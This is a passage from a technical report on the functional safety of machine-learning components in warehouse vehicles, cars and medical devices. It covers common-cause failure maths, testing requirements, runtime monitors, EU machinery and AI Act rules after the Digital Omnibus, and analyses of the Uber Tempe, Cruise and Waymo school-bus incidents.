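Independence is a generous assumption, since a dark corner or an unusual posture can defeat both detectors. Let r be the number of encounters per hour, p the miss probability of each detector, and β the share of each detector's misses that come from a common cause and therefore affect both. The rate of dangerous misses is then

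λ = r × [βp + ((1 − β)p)²]

| Arrangement | Dangerous misses per hour | Multiple of the SIL 2 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Model and fully independent monitor | 0.00001 | 10 |
| Model and monitor, 10% of misses shared | 0.001008 | about 1,000 |

In the last row, the shared misses contribute 0.001 and the coincidental ones only 0.0000081. Fixing weaknesses that the detectors don't share would therefore barely reduce the combined miss rate. Even if each detector missed only one person in 10,000, the vehicle could meet SIL 2 only if fewer than one in 1,000 of those misses had a shared cause.

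Hardware engineers use the same factor. For a humanoid robot with two contactors (heavy-duty relays) that cut the power, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses a β of 10 per cent and describes it as conservative. If each relay welded shut once in 10 million hours, this β would give a shared failure rate of 10⁻⁸ an hour, a hundredth of the SIL 2 limit. The shared rate is this low because each relay rarely fails. The model's error rate is 0.01 an hour, so the same β gives a shared rate of 0.001 an hour, a thousand times the limit.

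There is also little reason to think that 10 per cent is conservative for software. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Daniels and Tudor describe, separate teams wrote programs to the same requirements. More than one program failed on the same test substantially more often than expected. Hatton later calculated from these data that a majority vote among three versions was 5 to 9 times as reliable as a single version, which is useful but much less than if the versions had failed independently.

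Repeated images can create the same illusion. Pai's example is a system that uses a neural network to warn pilots of no-entry signs while they taxi. The system is allowed to miss a sign in at most two out of 10,000 taxi operations. It examines 12 images and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. If the results for the 12 images are independent, a network that misses the sign in 10 per cent of images causes the system to fail about once in 20,000 operations, which is within the limit. But if glare that hides the sign in one image hides it in all 12, the system fails in one operation out of 10, which is 500 times the limit.

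If developers add the model's rate of dangerous failures to the hardware's, the sum has to fit within the limit. At SIL 2 the limit is 10⁻⁶ per hour, so hardware that fails dangerously 4 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour leaves 6 × 10⁻⁷ for the model. A team that compares each rate with the limit separately could approve a function whose total rate is almost twice the limit.

### How much testing a low rate requires

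If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of running for T hours without one is e^(−λT). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below λ, the test has to be so long that a vehicle failing at rate λ would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it without a failure:

T = −ln(0.05)/λ

For a rate of 0.000001 failures an hour, T is about 3 million hours. One vehicle running day and night would need about 342 years, and a fleet of 100 would need about 3.4 years. If one dangerous failure occurs, T rises to about 4.7 million hours.

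An informative annex of IEC 61508, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, gives a figure of 30 million hours for SIL 2. It uses the same formula but takes the strict end of the band, 10⁻⁷. When a manufacturer claims to have tested enough for a SIL, an assessor should therefore ask which end of the band it used.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The rate is constant. A camera that slowly gets dirty violates this assumption, and so does a warehouse that is busier before Christmas.
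- Test conditions represent operation. Three million hours in empty aisles contain no encounters and provide no evidence about detecting people.
- The model stays the same. If the developers retrain it after 2 million hours, they have to start again unless they can justify keeping the old results.
- Somebody notices every dangerous failure. If the model misses a worker who jumps aside, its own log contains no record of her.

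The third assumption is especially awkward for machine learning. Morikawa and Matsubara consider "proven in use", the argument that a component is safe because of its long record, the cheapest of their five approaches. But they note that it rules out retraining, so a company would have to leave known weaknesses in the model to preserve the record.

Developers can save time by counting encounters instead of hours. At 10 encounters an hour, 3 million hours correspond to 30 million encounters, which can be produced much faster on a test track or in a simulator than they occur in a warehouse. But the results are valid only if the mix of encounters and the simulated images are realistic enough.

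Statistical testing becomes infeasible at higher SILs. In *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that statistical methods can't establish the reliability of life-critical software because they require far too much testing. Littlewood and Strigini also accepted that year that tests cannot confirm extremely high reliability.

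### Building an estimate from separate channels

Werling and colleagues try to reduce testing by measuring each channel of their two-out-of-three braking design separately. In 1,000 test encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice.

It would be rash to conclude that the first sensor never fails. Werling and colleagues use a Bayesian estimate, which starts from the assumption that every failure probability is equally likely and updates it with the test results:

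estimated probability = (failures + 1)/(trials + 2)

This gives estimated miss probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002 for the three sensors. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testers who treated the car as a black box would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so the method reduces the data required by a factor of 100.

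The saving depends on independence, which 1,000 encounters can't establish. If even a tenth of the first sensor's misses coincided with misses by another, these shared misses would add about 10⁻⁴, nine times the original estimate. Radar and lidar, for example, can both have difficulty distinguishing a stationary object from its background. Werling and colleagues recognise this danger and mention β-factor models, but point out that failures are too rare to estimate the factor reliably.

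Their alternative is to identify the shared causes and model them explicitly in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each quantity to those that influence it. Rain, for instance, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery. A calculation that treats detection and braking separately would underestimate how often a late detection coincides with a long braking distance.

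Engineers run designed experiments to find out which influences matter. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data on four possible influences on detection distance. They first changed one influence at a time over 100 runs and found two that mattered. Testing all combinations took 96 runs and showed that the angle of the obstructing car also mattered, especially in combination with the speed of the approaching car. The first design would have left the angle out of the risk model.

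The simulation then draws its random situations from the network. For the partly blocked lane, 100,000 samples gave a 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ chance of a severe or fatal injury per encounter, before the designers limited the car's speed relative to the next lane. With one encounter every 50 hours, the risk is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, seven times the illustrative rate for human drivers in all situations.

This method suits a trained model better than a single β because it gives reasons for the dependence, but it covers only the shared causes someone thought to include. It also doesn't combine everything into one number, because the simulation covers only performance errors. Hardware faults and programming mistakes stay under ISO 26262, with a separate fault tree for random hardware failures where the standard requires one. Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 takes the component targets as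 given. They also suggest that a numerical analysis could cover the interaction between software faults and performance limits. The industry would first have to agree on the assumptions, perhaps in a revised standard.

### What monitors and safe states can contribute

A monitor without AI, such as a laser scanner, can avoid much of this difficulty. According to Morikawa and Matsubara, if the monitor is sufficiently independent of the model, it can take over the SIL and developers can treat the model as non-safety-related. Under TR 5469's usage levels, this moves the model out of the safety function. If the scanner detects everyone in time and has a dangerous failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the vehicle meets SIL 2 however badly the model performs.

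But the scanner has to cover the whole hazard. Suppose it sweeps a horizontal plane at shin height. It detects a crouching worker, but not someone on a low platform who leans into the aisle above the beam. If this happens in one encounter in 10,000, and the model misses one in 1,000 of these people, the gap alone produces 10⁻⁶ dangerous misses an hour, which reaches the SIL 2 limit. The model may well be worse at recognising people who lean in from the side. If it misses one in 10 of them, the rate rises to 10⁻⁴ an hour.

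Other monitors check the model's output instead of measuring the surroundings. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested one on a pedestrian-detection network in a driving simulator. Their safety rule required an object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres to have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. They wrote this rule in signal temporal logic, a language for rules about how values may change over time, and automatically generated a small monitoring program from it. The monitor needed less than 0.1 per cent as much computing time as the network.

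The researchers ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The network failed in 31 of the difficult scenarios and gave no warning, but the monitor detected 29 of these failures (93.5 per cent). In one, low sun made the network lose a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor detected that an object it had been tracking had vanished. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios.

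These results are promising but provide little evidence for a SIL. With only 31 failures, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 79 to 99 per cent. Yang and Wang also say that they counted a failure when the network's output broke the same rule that the monitor checks, which partly guarantees a high detection rate. Even if the 93.5 per cent detection rate applied to the warehouse, it would reduce dangerous misses only from 0.01 to about 0.00065 an hour.

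In both failures that the monitor missed, the network classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a real pedestrian must never be labeled "statue". The simulator has a record of which objects are pedestrians, but a car on the road doesn't, so the car could enforce this rule only with another source of information. The crouching worker poses the same problem, because if the network never reports her, a monitor that uses only the network's output has nothing to check.

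Yang and Wang also argue that a monitor could allow a lower integrity level for each part of a function rated ASIL D. Werling and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 permits this only if each redundant part can meet the original safety requirement by itself. A monitor that detects 93.5 per cent of failures doesn't satisfy that condition.

Once a monitor detects a problem, the system must enter a safe state. Yang and Wang describe three responses: stop, switch to a backup, or continue with reduced performance, for example at a lower speed. The warehouse vehicle can usually just stop, but stopping a car suddenly on a motorway can cause a collision from behind. The warning also has to come early enough, since a stop command issued half a metre from the worker does little to protect her.

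False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Yang and Wang calculate that a monitor with no false alarms in 100 scenarios could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6 per cent. At 10 encounters an hour, that could mean a needless stop about every three hours, and staff might be tempted to switch the monitor off.

### Estimating the situations nobody has seen

All these calculations omit situations that never occurred in the tests. One way to estimate how common they are is to look at how often new ones still turn up. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the situations that have occurred exactly once:

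probability that the next situation is new ≈ types seen exactly once/total observations

Suppose the team records 10,000 encounters and sorts them by posture, clothing, lighting and position. If 20 types occur exactly once, the chance that the next encounter belongs to an unseen type is about 20/10,000, or 0.002. At 10 encounters an hour, the vehicle would meet a new type about every 50 hours. If the model misses the person in 1 of every 100 such encounters, that adds 0.0002 dangerous misses an hour, which is 200 times the SIL 2 limit. The team would have good reason to keep testing even if the model had detected everyone so far.

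The estimate depends heavily on how the team sorts the encounters. If the team ignores clothing, many of the 20 rare types may merge with common ones, which would lower the estimate without making the vehicle any safer. The formula also assumes that the encounters are independent and that future ones come from the same mix. Ten thousand encounters with the same five workers provide much less information than ten thousand independent ones. If no type occurs exactly once, the estimate is zero, but unseen types may still remain.

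The estimate also doesn't show what the unseen situations are or how dangerous they might be. An unseen situation in one hour out of 50 could be an unfamiliar jacket or a child in the aisle, and these carry very different risks. If the team counts encounters from the camera model's own log, it will leave out the people the model missed, so the record has to come from an independent sensor or a human observer.

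Werling and colleagues know of no method that guarantees a complete list of hazardous scenarios. They also warn that the mix of scenarios may shift after release, possibly because of the automated cars themselves. In their framework, a team examines every emergency manoeuvre in the customer fleet around the clock and can shut the system down on a stretch of road where unexpected incidents cluster. The warehouse equivalent would be to close an aisle to the vehicle after a cluster of unexplained scanner stops until someone finds the cause.

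## What do EU law and medical-device guidance require?

Even after calculating all these rates, a company can sell its warehouse vehicle in the EU only if the vehicle complies with product law, which doesn't specify how often a vehicle may fail to detect people. Machinery and medical devices are good sectors for testing how far the law covers AI, because both can contain trained models and the EU has regulated their AI differently since July 2026.

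### The Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces the machinery directive on 20 January 2027. Its essential health and safety requirements state what a manufacturer must achieve and mostly leave the method open. Harmonised standards provide the methods, and if a manufacturer follows one that the EU has officially referenced, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers.

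Several of the Machinery Regulation's requirements for control systems apply with or without AI. Hardware faults, errors in the control logic and reasonably foreseeable attacks must not lead to hazardous situations. Manufacturers must also identify the software and data that are critical for compliance and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. If a model stops the vehicle, the regulation leaves little doubt that its weights need this protection, whereas assessors could disagree about that under IEC 61508. The row on corrupted weights therefore gets grade 2.

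Other requirements concern machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy:

- The risk assessment must include hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended evolution.
- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Its safety software must record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
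- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times.

A machine may not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. For example, the warehouse vehicle could learn a quicker route but not a shorter stopping distance that endangers people.

Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines also need a remote supervisory function that alerts a supervisor to danger. The supervisor can use it only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. Depending on the risk assessment, the machine must work in an enclosed zone, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both.

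The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. A model that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly has it, but the vehicle's camera model has fixed weights and changes only when developers retrain it. A narrow reading of the term would exclude such a model, while a broad reading would include it because machine learning produced its behaviour. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that third-party assessment is compulsory for self-evolving safety components that use machine learning. On the narrow reading, the camera model would fall under that blanket rule no more than ordinary devices for detecting people do.

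Training data appear only in the rules on technical documentation. For autonomous or sensor-fed machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the manufacturer must describe, "where appropriate", the data and the development, testing and validation processes. A manufacturer could meet this duty by stating that the training set contains no crouching people. If the vehicle then hit a crouching worker, it would probably violate the general rule on errors in the control logic, but no specific rule would have required the manufacturer to look for the gap beforehand. Unrepresentative training data therefore gets grade 1.

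The regulation makes an exception to the general rule when the state of the art doesn't allow a manufacturer to meet an objective fully. The design must then approach the objective as far as possible, but the regulation doesn't specify how close it must come. Manufacturers of AI safety functions are likely to need this exception because every neural network makes some errors.

### What the Digital Omnibus moved

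The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the more specific requirements. It treats AI in a product as high-risk if two conditions are met. The AI must be a safety component or the product itself, and the product must need third-party assessment under a law listed in the Act's Annex I. If that law is in Section A, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, in addition to the product law. If it is in Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and the product law has to supply the rest.

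The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B when it came into force on 27 July 2026. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the instruction. The new requirements must reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act, give a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028.

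The table compares duties under the AI Act with those under the Machinery Regulation as it will apply in January 2027. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the amended text of the AI Act duties.

| AI Act duty | Machinery counterpart | What awaits the delegated act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Risk assessment, including foreseeable self-evolution | A process that continues throughout the system's life |
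| Data governance | A description of the data, where appropriate | Relevant and sufficiently representative data; checks for bias |
| Technical documentation | Risk assessment, drawings, test reports; source code on request | More detail about the model and its training |
| Logging | Interventions and software versions for five years; safety decisions of self-evolving systems for one year | Logs intended for monitoring performance in use |
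| Information for users | Instructions and remaining risks; planned actions explained to operators of self-evolving machines | The model's accuracy and known limitations |
| Human oversight | Remote supervision of autonomous mobile machines; possibility of correction | Measures against excessive trust in AI |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Errors and attacks must not create hazardous situations | Declared accuracy; measures against poisoned data and deceptive inputs |
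| Quality management | Measures to keep series production in conformity | A system that also covers data and model development |
| Monitoring and incident reports | General duties concerning unsafe products | A monitoring plan for the AI; reports of serious incidents |

Data governance is the largest gap between the current machinery rules and the AI Act, because the machinery rules require a description of the data but set no standard for its quality. The logging requirements are much closer, and the machinery rules even require manufacturers to keep some records for longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum. But manufacturers have to keep these records only to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request, so no one has to check them for signs of drift.

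The right-hand column shows what the new rules can reasonably be expected to require, though the final law may differ. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) expects them to reflect the AI Act's duties on risk management, data, documentation, quality management, monitoring and incident reporting. The Commission still has to decide how the rules will reflect each duty. There was no sign of a delegated act for machinery by late November 2026.

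Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may use harmonised standards or common specifications made under the AI Act to gain a presumption of conformity. This option is of limited help for now. The AI Act standards are late, which the Omnibus gives as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, and the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP reported in August, in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), that no harmonised machinery standards on AI were available either. In addition, the Commission has not yet written most of the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI, to which the presumption applies.

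The delegated act may also miss the industry's most common kind of model, which is trained once and then frozen. It will cover AI that counts as high-risk under the AI Act, and that status depends on whether third-party assessment is required. If the camera model isn't self-evolving, the vehicle may not need such an assessment, and the new data requirements may not apply, even though legislators intended them for AI in machines.

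The Omnibus also revised the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers them. Automation and user assistance alone don't count as safety functions. The navigation model is meant to automate driving, so it would qualify only under the second condition. If it drove too close to a worker while performing as specified, the manufacturer could argue that it hadn't failed or malfunctioned.

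### The dispute over double assessment

EUROGIP explains that without the move, a manufacturer would in principle have had to assess an AI safety component under the AI Act and then the complete machine, including that component, under the Machinery Regulation. Medical-device companies make the same argument about their products. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, from the trade association MedTech Europe, gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Device law already requires evidence of clinical validity, surveillance after release and safety management throughout the product's life, so the association argues that a separate procedure for the AI would add no meaningful check for patients. The cost matters because about 90 per cent of Europe's more than 38,000 medical technology companies are small or medium-sized, according to the European Commission's proposal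 to revise the device rules.

MedTech Europe's argument is convincing about paperwork but weaker about the content of the requirements. The Omnibus describes the AI Act's requirements as a complement to product law that addresses risks such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and notes that manufacturers may integrate the work of meeting them into their existing risk and quality management. One assessor can check both sets of requirements in one visit, which removes the duplication but keeps every requirement. MedTech Europe's claim that nothing would be lost is true only if device law already contains equivalents of all the AI Act's requirements, such as those on training data.

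In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to the move for machinery. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The emergency brake doesn't engage, and the driver and safety representative have no record of whether the sensors or the training data were to blame. They call the period until August 2028 a two-year limbo and add that standards can't create protections that legislation doesn't guarantee. They also worry that narrowing the definition of "safety component" further could exclude AI-supported braking.

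Their complaint about the record identifies a real gap. The Machinery Regulation would require a record for the authorities if the braking system counts as self-evolving, but it would give the driver no right to see it. The complaint about limbo is only partly fair. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules by a year for all products in Annex I, so machinery would have had to wait until 2 August 2028 even if it had stayed in Section A. But the move removed the guarantee that the AI Act's duties would apply to machinery on that date. They will start to apply to medical devices then without further legislation, whereas those for machinery depend on the Commission finishing its work and on Parliament and the Council not objecting.

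When members of the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices to Section B, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) similarly objected that the devices would keep the label "high-risk" without meaningful high-risk obligations. According to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*, the Council wanted to keep parallel requirements under both regimes, and medical devices stayed in Section A. The same objection now largely applies to the interim position of machinery.

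The arrangement for medical devices may not last. The Commission's proposal of December 2025 would make device law the primary framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2026) supports this but wants a clear timeline for integrating the AI requirements. Separately, the Omnibus requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where Section A laws already give equal or better protection, so that it can limit the matching AI Act duties. Guidelines on combining the two regimes are due by 1 August 2027.

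### Risk management for medical devices

Manufacturers of medical devices usually manage risk under ISO 14971. They identify hazards and the sequences of events that could expose someone to them, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and compare the risk with criteria they have set. They then reduce risks where necessary, judge whether the benefits outweigh the overall remaining risk, and collect information after release. The process applies equally to a broken power supply and a wrong diagnosis, but because it is a general duty, it does not count as covering any particular AI-specific cause of harm in a coverage table.

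In June, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, which explains how to apply each step of ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning but adds no requirements to that standard. The final draft recommends a team that includes people who understand machine learning, computing platforms, software validation, usability and clinical work.

The draft also distinguishes a model's acceptance criteria from the criteria for acceptable risk. Manufacturers should set the model's criteria at the start of development, because test results could otherwise influence them.

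A hypothetical program illustrates how AI causes fit into the process. It examines chest X-rays and flags possible collapsed lungs so that radiologists read those images first.

| Step in ISO 14971 | Few training images from portable X-ray machines | New image-processing software at a hospital | Too much trust in the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | The program misses a collapsed lung on a portable image, and treatment comes too late | Changed contrast makes the program miss more cases | Staff leave unflagged images until the next day |
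| Risk estimation and evaluation | Measure misses on portable images separately and estimate the harm from delay | Test the program on images with altered contrast | Observe how long unflagged images wait |
| Risk control | Add portable images to the training set, or exclude portable machines from the intended use | Reject images from untested software | Limit the waiting time for every image |
| After release | Compare the miss rate between types of machine | Have radiologists check a monthly sample, with a set trigger for retraining | Track waiting times and late diagnoses |

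The gap in the data and the new software both increase the model's error rate. Excessive trust makes each error more harmful because nobody corrects it in time. The manufacturer therefore has to analyse all three together. A miss rate that is tolerable when radiologists read every image within an hour may not be when they wait a day.

The specification helps most with finding such causes. The testing and consulting organisation NSF, in *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), praises a table of 15 examples that link hazards to sequences of events, harms and possible controls. The examples cover topics including data quality, overfitting, bias and overtrust. The specification also treats planned retraining separately from continuous learning, and calls for the risk management plan to include triggers for retraining and criteria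 for returning to an earlier version.

The specification gives much less help with deciding what is good enough. NSF notes that it mentions sample sizes, the reliability of annotations and thresholds for detecting drift, but doesn't develop any of them. The manufacturer of the X-ray program would learn that it should test portable images, but not whether it needs 50 or 5,000. The specification also excludes large language models and generative AI. NSF considers this boundary unclear, because those models also fit the specification's definition of machine learning and some devices use them only to classify.

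The specification is guidance, so it gets grade 1 for most AI causes. It may carry more weight in practice, because a manufacturer can hardly call a hazard unforeseeable if ISO has listed it. From August 2028, the AI Act's data requirements should raise the grade for unrepresentative data to at least 2 for medical devices in the high-risk category.

### When compliance and coverage come apart

A product can comply with the law simply because of when it was first sold, even if its developers left important causes unexamined. Under the Omnibus, a company that lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply may keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting those rules, unless it significantly changes the design. So the maker of the X-ray program could sell the original version for years, while retraining it to recognise portable images might trigger a full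 assessment. The exemption spares companies from certifying old products again, but it can also discourage them from fixing a known weakness.

Conversely, a vehicle may be safer than any competitor's and still be illegal to sell. This can happen if a manufacturer tests its warehouse vehicle thoroughly, adds an independent laser scanner and writes an excellent safety case, but the vehicle's self-evolving control system doesn't keep the required decision records. It can also happen if the manufacturer certifies the vehicle itself when the law requires a third party. These duties help authorities investigate and enforce the law, so a safety engineer has no reason to include them in a coverage table.

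A functional safety analysis can also miss harm to fundamental rights. If the vehicle's camera model reacts too strongly to wheelchairs, the vehicle may stop whenever a worker who uses one enters the aisle. Under functional safety, each stop is a safe outcome. If the manager responds by moving the worker to a worse job, the worker has suffered discrimination without being in physical danger, and no row in the hazard analysis covers that harm.

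The AI Act's data rules require providers to look for biases that could harm health and safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. All three parts of this duty will apply directly to medical devices. For machinery, the Commission has to express them as "health and safety requirements" in an annex that deals with physical hazards, ergonomics and stress. It could easily require providers to look for biases that cause collisions but not for those that lead to someone losing a job.

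## What do accidents show about the gaps that remain?

Coverage tables, standards and laws start from causes that somebody anticipated. Accident investigators work backwards from the harm, so their findings provide an outside test. An assessor can check whether each causal finding appears among the hardware and software causes of functional safety, on the published lists of AI causes, on both or on neither.

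### A death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car with Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It found no mechanical defects, and the driving system had reported no sensor or system failures. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, about 107 metres away, but the software kept changing its label for her:

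| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternately | Along the next lane and standing still, alternately |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
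| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions. It therefore treated a person walking steadily towards the car's lane as a series of new objects, each either standing still or travelling along the lane it was in. The software also didn't assume that people would cross away from a marked crossing. It could still have predicted her crossing from her movement, but only if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, which it never did.

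The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms could otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. After the wait, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce the severity. Uber had also limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. At that rate, a car travelling at a steady speed needs 1.4 seconds to reach full deceleration, longer than the time left. Removing the one-second wait alone would therefore have helped only a little. After the crash, Uber removed the wait and raised the limit on the rate of increase to 20 m/s³, which cuts the time to full deceleration to 0.35 seconds.

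The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off when it was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly.

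The last safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It named her distraction as the probable cause and listed inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors, attributing both to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The division that tested the cars had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also had the duties of a safety manager.

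### A pedestrian dragged in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent found the car had correctly tracked both the woman and the other vehicle before the impact. The car could not have predicted the accident. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the car slowed only slightly before hitting her. Its left wheel ran over her, and it stopped.

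The car's software mistook the frontal impact for a side collision, and it was programmed to respond to those by pulling over. Instead of staying where it was, the car drove towards the kerb and dragged her about six metres.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes two further errors. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track her. The software also failed to detect that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors or the maintenance.

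After a scraped door, it makes sense for a car to pull over so that it doesn't block traffic. After a collision with a pedestrian, any movement is dangerous until the system has established that nobody is under the car. Cruise's design made the choice between pulling over and staying still depend on one classification of the impact, without an effective check for a person underneath.

### Driverless cars and stopped school buses

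Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped for a school bus that shows its stop signals. Waymo's driverless cars have repeatedly failed to do so in Austin, and they have passed school buses in Atlanta too. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) after a media report about one Atlanta case. The car had stopped for a bus and then driven around it, close to students who were getting off.

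In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars, and it explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August, Waymo released a new method for predicting what other road users would do. With this method, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo changed the software so that staying stopped took priority over clearing the way, and updated every car by 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

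The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes another violation, in Austin on 12 January. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

Waymo's fix could not have prevented this error, because the fix addressed a different cause of the same hazard. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall was adequate. The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had updated the cars. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The NTSB is also still investigating, and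 Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### Sorting the findings

| Case | Finding | List | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Labels kept changing | AI | Unreliable in an unusual situation |
| Tempe | Each new label erased the track | Both | An ordinary software rule that is dangerous with an unstable classifier |
| Tempe | No provision for crossing mid-road | Both | A specification mistake and a poorly specified operating domain |
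| Tempe | Late and limited braking | Functional safety | A protective function that acts too late |
| Tempe | Factory braking switched off | Functional safety | Loss of a protective device |
| Tempe | Inattentive operator | Both | Foreseeable misuse and an unsuitable degree of automation |
| Tempe | Weak safety management | Neither | Not a technical cause, though it left the others uncontrolled |
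| San Francisco | Legs detected but not tracked | AI | Unreliable in a rare situation |
| San Francisco | Frontal impact classified as a side collision | One or the other | Depends on whether a trained model or a hand-written rule made the decision |
| San Francisco | Pull-over after the impact | Functional safety | Wrong safe state for the situation |
| School buses | New prediction method activated an old rule | Both | A modification with side effects, and a wrong prediction |
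| School buses | Wrong answer from a remote agent | Neither | No clear entry for people who give a model wrong information |

Ten of the 12 findings fit on at least one list. Most describe functional insufficiencies rather than broken equipment. The four that fit on both are the kind of cause that interaction rows are meant to find. For example, a software engineer could reasonably discard an object's history when its label changes if the labels are reliable, and an AI engineer could tolerate some wrong labels if the tracker still follows the object. In Tempe, the labels were unreliable and the tracker did not keep following the object.

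Some of these classifications are debatable. The one-second wait was a design decision about braking, but Uber introduced it to deal with false alarms from perception. A team that examined only the brakes might have removed the wait and caused unnecessary emergency stops. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the wait, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h.

### Which gaps recur?

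Human supervision is the gap that shows up in the widest range of accidents. The Tempe operator wasn't watching the road, and the remote agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer to a direct question. The NTSB had also found driver inattention and overreliance on automation in crashes at Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. The agency cites research showing that people become worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer, so a better model can make its supervisor less effective. If a coverage table lists a person as the control for a cause, it should require evidence that the person can control it. For remote agents, a company could mix recorded scenes with known answers into their normal work and measure the error rate.

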